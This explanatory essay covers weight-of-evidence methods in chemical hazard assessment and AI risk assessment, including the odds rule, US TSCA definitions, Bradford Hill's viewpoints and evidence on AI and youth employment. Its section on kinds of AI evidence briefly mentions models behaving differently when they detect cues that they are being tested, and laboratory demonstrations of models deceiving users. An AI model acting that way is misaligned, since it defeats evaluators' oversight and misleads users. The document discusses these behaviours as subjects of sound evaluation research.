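# Weight of evidence: combining unlike kinds of evidence in hazard assessment and AI risk assessment

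## What it means to combine unlike evidence

Weight of evidence assessment means reaching one conclusion from several kinds of evidence. A regulator deciding whether a solvent causes cancer may have a few studies of factory workers, some experiments on rats and a larger number of laboratory tests on cells, and these seldom agree fully. Agencies that regulate chemicals, food and medicines have written procedures for such cases, and researchers have begun to propose similar ones for artificial intelligence (AI). People still dispute what "weight of evidence" means. *Guidance on the use of the weight of evidence approach* (Hardy, Benford and colleagues, 2017), written for the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), offers a workable definition: a process that integrates evidence to determine the relative support for possible answers to a question.

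Assessors assemble the evidence into groups, weigh it, and then integrate it. Each group is called a line of evidence and contains evidence of a similar type. Assessors decide how similar the evidence must be, so one panel may treat all studies of people as a single line, while another may separate studies of workers from studies of the general public. Many agencies also group evidence into broader evidence streams, usually human studies, animal studies and mechanistic evidence. Mechanistic evidence concerns how an agent produces an effect, rather than whether the effect occurs. Evidence integration combines the judgements on the separate streams into one conclusion.

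### Hazard, risk and the four steps

Much confusion in this field comes from mixing up hazard and risk. The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), the cancer agency of the World Health Organization, distinguishes them in its *Preamble* (2019), the document that governs its reviews. It defines a cancer hazard as an agent capable of causing cancer, and a cancer risk as an estimate of the probability that cancer will occur at a given level of exposure. A carcinogen in a sealed drum is still a hazard, though it poses almost no risk. IARC identifies hazards even where the risk looks low, because low exposure may be widespread and nobody has measured exposure in many populations. In 2019 it changed the title of its series from the evaluation of carcinogenic "risks" to the identification of carcinogenic "hazards". An IARC classification therefore describes the strength of the evidence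 that an agent can cause cancer, and two agents in the same class may cause very different numbers of cancers.

Getting from hazard to risk takes four steps, which a committee of the US National Research Council set out in 1983. The National Research Council's *Review of the Environmental Protection Agency's Draft IRIS Assessment of Formaldehyde* (2011), a critique of one chemical assessment by the US environmental regulator, still treats them as the standard framework:

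1. Hazard identification: does the agent cause the adverse effect at all?
2. Dose-response assessment: how does the size or frequency of the effect change with the amount of exposure? EFSA calls this step hazard characterisation.
3. Exposure assessment: how often, for how long and at what levels do people meet the agent?
4. Risk characterisation: given the other three, how much harm should we expect, and how uncertain is that estimate?

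Suppose toxicologists estimate that a lifetime of breathing the solvent at a certain concentration causes one extra cancer in every 10,000 people. If 50,000 workers breathe it at that concentration, the expected toll is five extra cancers. The toll would be zero if nobody breathed it, but the hazard would be unchanged. Assessors may have to weigh unlike evidence at any of the four steps, but they need to most at the first, where they must judge whether a substance causes harm and no single experiment on people could ethically settle the question.

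### Why an average will not do

Averaging is appropriate only when several studies have measured the same quantity in comparable ways. Statisticians then pool the results by meta-analysis, which gives a single estimate with a margin of error. Ten studies of solvent workers, each reporting how much more common liver cancer is among those exposed, might qualify. But the rat experiment counts tumours at doses far above anything a worker breathes, and the cell test measures DNA damage in a dish, so the three kinds of evidence share no unit. A panel could invent one, say a score from 1 to 5, and give the worker studies 2 and the other two 5 each, but it is hard to say what the resulting average of 4 would measure.

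The deeper problem is that the streams bear on different questions. An epidemiologist can learn whether exposed people get cancer more often than other people, a toxicologist whether a dose gives rats tumours, and a cell biologist whether the substance acts the way carcinogens do. The regulator wants to know whether the solvent causes cancer in people. Hardy and colleagues describe this gap with two properties. Reliability is the extent to which the information is correct, and relevance is how much it would contribute to the answer if it were fully correct. A careful rat experiment can be very reliable but of doubtful relevance, while a study of workers is directly relevant but may be unreliable because nobody assigned the exposure at random.

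Each stream of evidence also has its own typical errors. The National Research Council's committee said that a reviewer of a human study should check how the investigators chose the participants, whether they measured exposure and illness without bias, and whether some other factor could explain the link. For an animal study, the committee's list covers the species and sex, the spacing and duration of doses, and whether the effect matters for humans. Adding more evidence of the same kind does not correct an error the studies share. If none of ten worker studies recorded smoking, and the exposed workers smoked more, pooling the ten produces a narrower margin of error around a wrong number. Hardy and colleagues point out more generally that common forms of meta-analysis capture only weaknesses that show up as variation in the data.

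Combining unlike kinds of evidence is useful because their biases differ. For example, smoking habits can distort a study of cancer in people, but they cannot explain tumours in caged rats. When methods with unrelated biases agree, bias is a poor explanation for the agreement. Researchers use the term "triangulation" for deliberately combining methods in this way.

In Hardy and colleagues' account, a well-defined question has one correct answer, so when streams of evidence conflict, assessors should first look for differences in reliability or relevance that could explain the disagreement. For example, the solvent might cause tumours in rats through a process that human cells lack. The rat result would then be sound but irrelevant to humans, and mechanistic work would reveal this. If the conflict remains after such checks, the assessors may have missed a flaw or treated two questions as one.

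Hardy and colleagues also distinguish standalone from complementary lines of evidence. The worker studies and the rat studies are standalone, since each gives some answer to whether the solvent causes cancer. Hazard data and exposure data are complementary, since neither yields an estimate of risk without the other. Assessors can weigh standalone lines against each other, but to combine complementary lines they need a model of how the lines fit together, as in the multiplication that gave five cancers. Averaging complementary lines could wrongly give a medium risk for a strong hazard with no exposure.

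### Three families of method

Hardy and colleagues sort the existing methods into four categories. The loosest is best professional judgement, in which experts list the evidence, discuss it and announce a conclusion without using a formal method. Readers can see the evidence and the conclusion but not how the experts got from one to the other. The other three categories correspond roughly to three families of more explicit methods.

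Rule-based integration uses a published table. Experts rate each stream of evidence, in words such as "sufficient" or "limited", and the table converts the combination of ratings into an overall category. IARC and the Office of Health Assessment and Translation (OHAT), part of the US National Toxicology Program, both work this way. A simplified rule might classify an agent as a known hazard if the human evidence is strong, regardless of the animal evidence, and as a probable hazard if the human evidence is weak but the animal evidence is strong. Two panels that agree on the ratings must agree on the category, and a critic can point to the exact rating in dispute. The drawback is that whoever wrote the table decided in advance, for every chemical, how much a rat study counts beside a worker study. The ratings also still depend on judgement, and a small difference at a cut-off can change the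 category.

Under structured judgement, a panel works through a list of considerations, explains what the evidence shows on each, and then decides the verdict itself. The US Surgeon General's reports on smoking are the classic example. Their considerations include whether different studies in different populations find the same association, whether exposure came before the disease, and whether more exposure brings more disease. The 2004 report added a standard four-level scale for the verdict: the evidence is sufficient to infer a causal relationship, suggestive but not sufficient, inadequate to infer its presence or absence, or suggestive of no causal relationship. Structured judgement suits awkward cases that a table doesn't cover. But two competent panels can go through the same list and reach different verdicts, and the method gives no way to tell which is wrong.

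The third family is calculation with probabilities. Hardy and colleagues advise assessors to consider it first because a well-conducted quantitative analysis will generally be more rigorous than the alternatives. They add that the evidence may be too varied for it and that the numbers may leave out things that matter. But if assessors can't express their final conclusion quantitatively at all, they argue, the probability of each answer could be anywhere between 0% and 100%, and the assessors should ask whether the evidence supports any conclusion. That seems right as a test of honesty, although a panel can pass it by giving a wide range.

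In practice, assessors combine these families of methods. A panel might pool the worker studies by meta-analysis, rate the result, and enter the rating in a table.

### The odds rule

The simplest way to calculate with standalone items of evidence is a rule about odds. Odds compare the probability that a hypothesis is true with the probability that it is false, so that odds of 1 to 4 mean a probability of 1 in 5, or 20%. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how many times more probable that evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if a rival hypothesis is true. The rule is:

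posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio 1 × likelihood ratio 2 × …

Bayes's theorem gives a rule for combining evidence. The probability of a hypothesis H given evidence E is P(E given H) × P(H) ÷ P(E). Dividing this by the same expression for a rival hypothesis cancels P(E) and leaves the prior odds multiplied by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of E given H divided by its probability given the rival. A second item of evidence multiplies the odds by its own likelihood ratio, provided the two items are independent given H and also given the rival. If they are not, multiplying the ratios misstates their joint weight.

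The solvent example can be worked through with invented numbers. From experience with related chemicals, a panel starts at odds of 1 to 4 that the solvent causes liver cancer in people. Rats then develop tumours, which the panel judges three times as probable if the solvent is a human carcinogen as if it is not. The odds rise to 3 to 4, a probability of about 43%. The solvent also damages DNA in a cell test, as do 90% of carcinogens and 45% of non-carcinogens. That result is twice as probable if the solvent is a carcinogen, so the odds rise to 6 to 4, or 60%.

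The example shows why a test's hit rate can mislead on its own. The test catches 90% of carcinogens, but a positive result only doubles the odds because 45% of harmless substances also test positive. A negative result would have been more informative, since only 10% of carcinogens test negative, against 55% of harmless substances. It would have lowered the probability that the substance is a carcinogen from about 43% (odds of 3 to 4) to about 12%.

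There are two serious objections. The first is that the result depends on the starting point. The same evidence that takes a panel from 20% to 60% would take a more suspicious panel, starting at even odds, to 86%, and a sceptical one, starting at odds of 1 to 20, to 23%. Assessors can partly address this by publishing the likelihood ratios separately, so that readers can apply their own prior. The second objection, which is harder to answer, is that somebody has to supply the ratios, and for a one-off rat study there is seldom a large set of past cases from which to count them. Assessors therefore rely on expert judgement, as in the other two families, but here they express it as a number that others can challenge.

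### Kinds of evidence about AI

Hazard differs from risk for AI, as it does for chemicals. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that AI companies' safety frameworks set thresholds for model capabilities, which are only the source of risk. To estimate the risk of AI-aided crime, they multiply the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a successful attempt. Six kinds of evidence bear on AI hazard and risk.

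A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which evaluators score AI models. It is inexpensive, and evaluators can run it on many models. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body of nine countries and the European Union, warns of three problems in its guide *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. A benchmark no longer separates the best models once they all score highly. Models may have seen the questions during training. A model may also behave differently when the input contains cues that it is being tested.

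The odds rule also shows that clean results are weak evidence against rare failures. Suppose a tester sends 300 independent prompts and gets no harmful answer. If the rival hypothesis is that the model answers harmfully once in 100 prompts, a clean run would happen only about 5% of the time, so the result favours a harmless model by about 20 to 1. If the suspected rate is once in 100,000, a clean run would happen 99.7% of the time, so the result barely changes the odds. Favouring a harmless model by 20 to 1 over that rate would take about 300,000 prompts with no harmful answer. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, audited eight sets of tests with a more general version of this reasoning and found them adequate for frequent harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

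Red teaming is testing in which experts try to get a system to behave harmfully or give harmful help. Unlike a benchmark, a red team can adapt to the model it is testing. However, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cautions that a red team's failure to find a risk does not mean the risk is low, and that results vary with who is on the team, their instructions and the tools available to the model. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) adds that the exercise usually ends once harmful text appears, so it does not show whether a user could act on the text or whether a web search would have served as well.

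An uplift study supplies that missing comparison by measuring how well people do a task with and without AI help. It is the closest thing here to a controlled trial. Murray and colleagues object that such studies are expensive and go out of date with each new model. People also use the word "uplift" differently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) explains that safety researchers ask whether the gain in capability creates or amplifies risk, while others mean any measurable gain in human performance.

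In a laboratory demonstration, researchers build a situation in which a model shows some worrying behaviour, such as deceiving its user. One success establishes that the behaviour is possible, but not how often it would occur. Evaluators try to measure that with propensity evaluations, which test how likely a model is to behave in a certain way.

Incidents are real events in which an AI system contributed to harm or nearly did. Using them as evidence requires no extrapolation from the laboratory, but reporting is patchy. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a 2026 workshop report, cites a tracker at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that classifies more than 1,400 of them.

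A count of incidents is hard to turn into a rate because nobody records all the uses in which nothing went wrong. Murray and colleagues judged AI incident reports too scarce for robust quantitative analysis.

Expert argument is the sixth kind, and it takes two main forms. In an elicitation, specialists estimate a quantity separately, then discuss and revise their estimates, and an organiser combines the results. In a safety case, a developer sets out a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe in a given setting. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) attaches separate quality checks to each type of evidence in such a case, such as fair comparators for a comparative benchmark and openly stated assumptions for a risk model. The claims in a safety case are often complementary, meaning that the conclusion fails if any one of them does.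 Ten independent claims, each 95% certain, therefore support a conclusion that is only about 60% certain.

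## Disputes over the meaning of "weight of evidence"

EFSA's definition is one of several in use, and many authors use the phrase without defining it. The epidemiologist Douglas Weed documented this practice in a 2005 review. He searched PubMed, a database of medical research, for papers from 1994 to 2004 with "weight of evidence" in the title or abstract, and found 276. He reviewed 92 of them, made up of 71 from 2003 and 2004 and 21 earlier ones with the phrase in the title.

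Weed found that authors used "weight of evidence" in three ways. Some used it as a metaphor, for a collection of studies or for a method they never specified. A toxicologist who writes that "the weight of evidence" shows a solvent to be safe may mean only that she has read the studies and thinks it is safe. Others used the term for a method, such as meta-analysis, a list of criteria for judging causes, or a quality check on toxicology studies. Some of them meant only that they had considered all the evidence rather than a selection, and a few gave the evidence numerical weights. The third use was theoretical, as a label for a conceptual framework. Weed recommended that anyone who uses the term describe the concept and the method in full.

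Part of the dispute comes from the word "weight" itself. In slides for EFSA, the ecologist Glenn Suter uses a pair of scales to distinguish two meanings. "Weight" can mean the influence that one piece of evidence should have, like an object placed in a pan, or the balance of the whole body of evidence, one pan against the other. A rat study can therefore have great weight even when the evidence as a whole is evenly balanced. The term can also name the approach that uses these ideas, which Suter describes as often simply an expert narrative. SETAC, the Society of Environmental Toxicology and Chemistry, similarly notes that "weight of evidence" can refer to a concept or a procedure.

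Linkov, Loney, Cormier and colleagues (2009), in *Weight-of-evidence evaluation in environmental assessment*, observed that assessors had historically relied on professional judgement or on limited quantitative methods. They sorted the methods that go by the name into seven classes, running roughly from the least to the most quantitative:

1. Listing evidence: the assessor presents the lines of evidence and makes no attempt to combine them.
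2. Best professional judgement: experts combine them in discussion.
3. Causal criteria: experts work through a list of considerations about cause and effect.
4. Logic: a fixed qualitative scheme governs how assessors evaluate each line.
5. Scoring: assessors give each line a number or rank and combine the numbers.
6. Indexing: an empirical model turns the lines into a single measure.
7. Quantification: assessors use formal statistics or decision analysis.

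An assessor in the first class does not weigh the evidence at all, while one in the last may calculate a probability. Both can truthfully report that they took a weight of evidence approach, so a reader learns very little from the phrase alone about how they reached their conclusions.

### Good's exact sense

One definition leaves no such room. The British mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on German naval ciphers during the Second World War, defined the weight of evidence as the logarithm of the likelihood ratio:

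weight of evidence for H = log [P(E given H) ÷ P(E given not-H)]

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication in the odds rule into addition. Turing and Good measured the terms in decibans, which are ten times the logarithm to base 10. In the solvent example, the prior odds are −6.0 decibans, the rat tumours add 4.8 and the positive cell test adds 3.0. The total of 1.8 decibans matches the earlier odds of 6 to 4. A negative cell test would have contributed −7.4 decibans.

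Good's weight has a sign, a size and a unit, and it always compares one hypothesis with another. Regulators usually mean something closer to quality: a careful study gets more weight than a careless one, whichever hypothesis it supports. The two ideas are connected because poor quality brings Good's weight nearer to zero, by an amount that can be calculated. Suppose the laboratory mixed up its samples, so that half the time the result belongs to some other chemical, and 60% of those other chemicals test positive. A positive result is now 75% probable if the solvent is a carcinogen and 52.5% probable if it is not. The ratio of these probabilities falls from 2 to about 1.4, and the weight falls from 3.0 decibans to about 1.5.

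Good's definition, like the odds rule, needs somebody to supply the probabilities, and it gives no guidance on which evidence to collect. *The weight of scientific evidence in policy and law* (Krimsky, 2005) proposes a definition that does give this guidance. As quoted in Troutman's *Challenging Weight of the Evidence Methodology*, it defines the term as a process or method that takes into account all the scientific evidence relevant to a causal hypothesis. This rules out omitting a relevant study, but it allows an assessor to read every study and then give the inconvenient ones no weight.

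### The case against the phrase

Krimsky broadly supported the approach but found little discussion of what the term meant or what it contributed to knowledge, even as regulators increasingly favored it. He contrasted this with *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, the 1993 case in which the US Supreme Court required scientific testimony to rest on valid reasoning or methods. This standard is difficult for the approach because, although a laboratory can repeat a rat study, it is less clear how anyone could test the inference from that study and forty others to the conclusion that a chemical causes cancer in people.

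The dispute reached an appeals court in *Milward v. Acuity Specialty Products* (2011), where the judges allowed an expert to testify that benzene can cause a rare leukaemia. They cited Krimsky, as well as a group of cancer researchers who had been asked to rank the types of evidence and concluded that there should be no hierarchy. Schachtman Law (2026), a litigator's blog hostile to the approach, accuses the court of credulously adopting the claimant's argument. It also objects that Krimsky presented his article at a conference funded by an advocacy project in which he was active. Who paid for a conference has little bearing on whether a term is clear. But if judges reject a fixed ranking of evidence by type, the expert should explain to the court where the weights come from.

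Legal critics say that experts often give no such account. Schachtman Law's *WOE-fully Inadequate Methodology* calls the phrase vague and the approach an *ipse dixit*, an assertion that rests on the speaker's authority alone. The law firm Troutman offers lawyers practical ways to challenge experts who use the phrase this way. Both write for people who want testimony excluded, which is a reason for caution about their remedy, but their criticism is much the same as Weed's and Krimsky's.

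In 2014, a National Research Council committee concluded that the phrase "weight of evidence" had become too vague in practice to be of much scientific use. The committee was reviewing how the US Environmental Protection Agency prepares assessments for its Integrated Risk Information System (IRIS), a programme that evaluates the toxicity of chemicals. It preferred "evidence integration", which describes what assessors do at that stage of an assessment. The new name helps a little because it refers to a step that assessors have to carry out and can document. But it doesn't specify how to carry out that step, and an expert can still do it in private.

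### Definitions in US chemicals law

The EPA could not drop the phrase, because Congress had put it into law. The Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), the industrial chemicals law that Congress overhauled in 2016, requires the agency to base its main decisions on the weight of the scientific evidence. The Act also requires the "best available science" and lists five considerations for judging it, including relevance, documentation, the treatment of uncertainty and peer review, but it has no such list for judging the weight of the evidence.

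The EPA has since argued twice for defining "weight of evidence" and twice against it. According to the agency's *Procedures for Chemical Risk Evaluation Under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)* (2025), its 2017 draft rule left the term undefined so that the agency could stay flexible as the science changed. Some commenters wanted specific criteria, for consistency, while others feared that a definition would freeze the method. The final rule, published that July, defined the term. The EPA now argued that a definition would give the public confidence and make its decisions more predictable, and that the wording captured universal principles that would not hinder new science.

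Under a new administration, the EPA (2024) removed the definition, saying that codifying one was unnecessary and limited its ability to adapt. It also objected that the 2017 text had confused weight of evidence with systematic review, a documented procedure for finding, screening and appraising studies. The two overlap more than this objection suggests, since the agency's own description of a traditional systematic review ends with evidence integration. The objection is stronger when a full review is unnecessary. For example, if another authority has recently completed a sound hazard assessment, the EPA may want to weigh that assessment and the newer studies without starting the search again.

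In September 2025 the EPA proposed to restore a definition of "weight of evidence", but a different one from the one it had removed. It took the new text from Executive Order 14303, President Trump's May 2025 order on "gold standard science", as The Regulatory Review's *EPA Proposes Rollbacks to Chemical Regulation* also notes. The definitions compare as follows.

| Source | Meaning of the phrase | Status |
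|---|---|---|
| Good | The logarithm of the likelihood ratio | Mathematical definition |
| Krimsky | A process that takes into account all scientific evidence relevant to a causal hypothesis | Scholarly definition |
| EFSA guidance, 2017 | A process that integrates evidence to determine the relative support for possible answers | Guidance for EFSA's assessors |
| TSCA, as amended in 2016 | None given | In force |
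| EPA rule, 2017 | A systematic review method, with a protocol fixed in advance, for evaluating each evidence stream and integrating the streams by their strengths, limitations and relevance | Removed in 2024 |
| EPA rule, 2024 | None given; the agency relies mainly on four guidance documents | In force since July 2024 |
| Executive Order 14303, 2025 | An approach that considers each relevant item by its quality and relevance, then integrates the items openly before reaching a judgement | EPA proposed the same wording for its rule |

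The order adds a minimum list of criteria for judging quality and relevance: study design, fitness for purpose, replicability, peer review, and the transparency and reliability of the data. An assessor who interpreted replicability strictly would mark down some of the most relevant evidence, such as records of an accident that exposed a factory's workers to a chemical. Nobody can ethically repeat such an accident, although other researchers can reanalyse the records.

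The EPA had planned to publish its final rule in April 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *Toxic Substances Control Act in Transition*, but it did not send the rule to the White House budget office for review until 4 November. Legal 500's *EPA Sends Revised TSCA Risk Evaluation Procedures Rule To OMB For Review* (2026) reported on 23 November that the rule was still pending. Such reviews generally take up to 90 days, in this case until early February 2027, but the office can extend them. Until the rule takes effect, the EPA bases decisions on the weight of the scientific evidence without defining the term in its regulations. In 2026, according to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell, the EPA found "based on the weight of scientific evidence" that ethylene dichloride, a solvent and raw material for plastics, presents an unreasonable risk to workers under 15 conditions of use.

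### Flexibility and hidden judgement

The strongest argument for leaving the term undefined is that the evidence differs so much from case to case. In 2024 the EPA cited the National Academies of Sciences' conclusion that evidence on chemicals varies too much in type, quantity and quality for anyone to describe the evaluation in more than general terms. The agency's four guidance documents reflect this variety, covering ecological damage, cancer, screening for hormone effects, and IRIS assessments. A rule that suited a cancer question with thirty worker studies might be useless for a question about fish with two laboratory tests. The EPA also promised a written summary explaining its conclusions and its choice of main studies, and its rule requires it to document that each evaluation rests on the weight of the evidence.

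In the same document, the EPA acknowledged that weighing evidence inherently involves professional judgement. By the agency's account, critics of the removal feared that it would make the scientific standard less clear. An undefined term does make judgement harder to check, but the proposed definition would not necessarily make it easier. Suppose that studies of workers find no excess of liver cancer, while rats exposed to the same solvent develop tumours. One panel might give the worker studies more weight because they concern people, and another might give the rat studies more weight because the worker studies were small. Both panels could consider quality and relevance, integrate the evidence openly and only then make a judgement, as the wording of the executive order requires, and still reach opposite conclusions.

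A definition constrains assessors only if they can violate it. A panel would violate the order's definition by ignoring a relevant study or by reaching its verdict before integrating the evidence. The 2017 definition also ruled out writing the protocol after reading the studies. It was stricter in that respect, and would have made it harder for a panel to choose the method that gave the answer it wanted.

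Even the stricter 2017 definition, which required assessors to weigh evidence by its strengths and limitations, did not prevent the EPA from failing to do so for methylene chloride, a paint stripper and industrial solvent. The EPA evaluated the chemical and issued its restrictions while that definition was in force. In September 2026 a federal appeals court compared the agency's conclusion with the record and struck down both the restrictions and the finding of unreasonable risk behind them. *The East Fork Decision* (Bergeson, 2026) reports that the judges found the analysis arbitrary and unsupported by substantial evidence, and thought the EPA could not diminish or dismiss information in its own record without robust justification. According to Legal 500, one of their objections was that the agency had assumed workers went without protective equipment even where the record indicated otherwise.

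The flexibility argument therefore holds for the general definition but not for the individual assessment. Evidence on fish and evidence on factory workers may well need different methods, so there is no harm in Congress or the EPA leaving the choice open. Once the agency has picked a chemical and a question, however, the variety of other cases does not justify leaving the method open while assessors read the results. The 2024 rule partly addressed this by requiring the EPA to use and document systematic review methods, and the agency said it would keep writing protocols for individual chemicals. Such a protocol can state beforehand what would make a worker study too small to outweigh a positive animal result. The two panels might still disagree about that threshold, but they would have to do so before either knew which conclusion the threshold favoured.

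## Bradford Hill's viewpoints: from smoking to AI's effect on young workers' jobs

A protocol that fixes the method in advance must specify how assessors will judge whether one thing causes another. The best-known list for this is the nine "viewpoints" that Austin Bradford Hill (1965) set out in *The environment and disease* for deciding whether an association is causal. Hill was an English statistician who had spent fifteen years in the dispute over smoking and lung cancer, and that dispute makes his list easier to understand.

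### The case against smoking

Lung cancer was rare in the nineteenth century, but recorded deaths from it rose steeply in rich countries in the early twentieth, especially among men in cities. *The hazards of smoking and the benefits of cessation* recounts that some researchers attributed the rise to better diagnosis or car exhaust, while others noticed that men had also begun to smoke much more.

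A parallel rise in smoking and lung cancer is weak evidence that one causes the other, so researchers turned to studying individuals. In a case-control study, they ask people with a disease and people without it about their past. German researchers published two such studies of smoking in 1939 and 1943, and there were 25 by 1964, when a committee advising the US Surgeon General reported on smoking. *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer* gives their summary odds ratio as 5.43, so the odds of being a smoker were more than five times as high among the patients as in the comparison group. The odds ratios of single studies ranged from 0.8 to 35.4. Korteweg (1956), in *The Significance of Selection in Prospective Investigations*, found that such studies invariably implicated smoking, but he saw a serious objection in the choice of comparison group. Patients who already suspect cigarettes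 may also recall their smoking more fully than the comparison group does.

A cohort study avoids the problem of memory because researchers record the habits of healthy people and then follow them over time. Doll and Hill recruited 40,701 British doctors in the early 1950s, and *Epidemiological science and cancer control* notes that the follow-up lasted 50 years. The 1964 committee had seven cohorts, in which smokers died of lung cancer at 10.8 times the rate of non-smokers. It also had two American Tobacco Company studies of tobacco workers that found no excess. The committee dismissed these because the company had compared its workers with the general population, which includes people too ill to work, and did not know which individual workers smoked.

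Laboratory work added a different kind of evidence. In the 1950s, Ernst Wynder and colleagues painted mice with tar from cigarette smoke and produced skin cancers. Pathologists who examined smokers' airways after death found abnormal cells of a type that can precede cancer. Tar may not affect human lungs as it affects mouse skin, and abnormal cells don't always become cancer, but neither result depended on people's memories or on who had agreed to join a survey.

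### How strong a hidden cause would have to be

The statistician Ronald Fisher still objected. He suggested that an inherited trait might both incline people to smoke and make them prone to lung cancer, so that smokers would get more cancer even if cigarettes were harmless. In 1959, the American statistician Jerome Cornfield and his colleagues worked out how strongly such a trait would have to be linked to smoking to explain smokers' higher rate of lung cancer.

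Suppose smoking has no effect at all. Let p₁ be the share of smokers who carry the trait, p₀ the share of non-smokers who do, and r the number of times by which the trait multiplies the risk of lung cancer. The risk among smokers, relative to the risk among non-smokers, is then:

relative risk = [1 + p₁(r − 1)] ÷ [1 + p₀(r − 1)]

If the trait is more common among smokers and raises the risk, this figure is always smaller than p₁ ÷ p₀ and never exceeds r. To produce a ninefold risk, the trait must be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers, and it must itself multiply the risk of lung cancer at least nine times, usually many more. A trait found in 50% of smokers and 5% of non-smokers is ten times as common among smokers, but it would have to multiply the risk 161 times. If more than one non-smoker in nine carried the trait, no value of r would be large enough.

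Cornfield's group showed how large a rival cause must be to explain the association between smoking and lung cancer. *Cigarette Smoking and Lung Cancer* quotes their statement that no such agent had been "found or suggested". A cause that large would be hard to overlook, though the argument does not prove that smoking causes cancer. The argument does not help with small associations, because a modest hidden factor can produce them.

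### Hill's nine viewpoints

Hill's first viewpoint, strength, rests on the same reasoning. As quoted in *Assessing causality in epidemiology*, he argued that any other environmental explanation of the excess would need a feature of life so closely tied to smoking that it "should be easily detectable". The full list, close to the definitions in *Acute hepatitis of unknown aetiology in children*, is:

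1. Strength: a strong association is more likely to be causal than a weak one.
2. Consistency: different observers find the association in different places and with different instruments.
3. Specificity: one main factor predicts the outcome better than others do.
4. Temporality: the cause comes before the effect.
5. Biological gradient: more exposure brings more of the effect.
6. Plausibility: a reasonable theory explains how the cause could work.
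7. Coherence: a causal reading does not conflict with what else is known.
8. Experiment: results from experiments support the causal reading.
9. Analogy: an accepted effect in one area makes a similar effect in another easier to believe.

Hill did not want his viewpoints used as "hard and fast rules of evidence". *Causal Inference in Non-Allergic Asthma Associated with Obesity* quotes him as writing that none of them could bring "indisputable evidence" for or against a cause. EFSA repeats the warning in an annex to its draft *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies*, and adds that the evidence on most viewpoints can range from weak to strong. Ticking viewpoints off a list would hide that range. An analyst could also tick strength, gradient and plausibility for an association that a hidden factor produces, since that factor may have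 its own gradient and a plausible theory behind it. IARC's working groups consider several of the same viewpoints when they judge studies of people, but they also weigh them rather than count them.

Later writers usually make one exception, for temporality. A cause cannot follow its effect, so clear evidence that the effect came first refutes the claim, however well it does on the other eight viewpoints. A causal association can fail any of the others: it may be weak, its mechanism may not yet be understood, and for many harmful exposures an experiment would be unethical. Showing that the supposed cause came first is only weak evidence of causation, though, because many things happen before any given effect.

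### Triangulation and the weakness in "consistency"

Ten studies that agree are not always better evidence than two, because studies can agree by sharing an error, like the solvent studies that never recorded smoking. Hill wrote that the same result from precisely the same form of inquiry would not always add much, and that he put "a good deal of weight" on similar results reached in quite different ways. One-line summaries of Hill's consistency viewpoint tend to omit this.

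The odds rule shows how much it matters whether studies share a design. Suppose, with invented numbers, that studies of a certain design always come out positive when an effect is real. When there is no effect, there is a 30% chance that the design has a flaw that makes every such study positive. Without the flaw, each study has a 5% chance of a positive result by luck. A positive result from one study is then 3.0 times as probable if the effect is real as if it isn't. A second positive study of the same design raises the ratio only to 3.3, and further ones leave it at about that level. If the second study instead has a different design, with the same probabilities but an unrelated chance of a flaw, the ratio rises to 8.9.

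Triangulation applies this idea to the choice of studies. Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith (2017), in *Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology*, define it as strengthening causal inferences by integrating results from several approaches whose key sources of bias differ and are assumed to be largely unrelated. They ask for at least two approaches that address the same causal question. They also ask researchers to account for the duration and timing of the exposure each approach measures, identify each approach's main biases and, where they can, state the direction in which each bias would shift the result. Ideally, some biases act in opposite directions, because bias alone should then make the results differ.

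Their example concerns blood pressure and heart disease. It combines cohorts of 958,074 adults, 25 randomised trials of blood pressure drugs, and a study of people who inherited genes for lower pressure. All three linked lower pressure to less heart disease, but the estimated benefit was largest in the genetic study and smallest in the trials. Duration explains this order better than bias does. The trials lowered people's pressure for 4.6 years on average, the cohorts followed people for 13.2 years, and the genes had acted for a lifetime, about 55 years. Bias would predict a different order, because the likely errors exaggerate the benefit in the cohorts and the trials but barely affect the genetic study.

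Lawlor and colleagues do not count using several statistical methods on one dataset as triangulation. All the methods are affected by the same measurement errors and unrecorded factors, so they may all give the same wrong answer. Comparing their results is still a useful check on the statistical assumptions.

### A claim about young workers

Many people believe that AI has reduced the employment of young workers in jobs where it can do much of the work. The strongest evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses monthly records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million employees. The paper ranks occupations by how far language models could take over their tasks and divides them into five groups. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell about 11% in the two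 most exposed groups and rose about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other jobs (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). This shortfall was 15% in July 2025.

Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6%. Dismissals and resignations did not rise, so young workers lost ground mainly because firms hired fewer of them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say that these findings are descriptive and do not estimate what AI caused.

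The main rival explanation is remote work. Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue in *The Broken Ladder* that working from home makes juniors harder to supervise and slows their learning, so firms prefer experienced staff. The jobs that people can do from home are largely the jobs that AI can help with, and the two rankings of occupations have a correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean an identical order. Lambert and Schindler used records of 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from four countries. When they considered remote work and AI separately, an increase of two standard deviations in exposure to either one predicted a fall of about 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When they considered both together, the remote-work effect remained, while the AI effect shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

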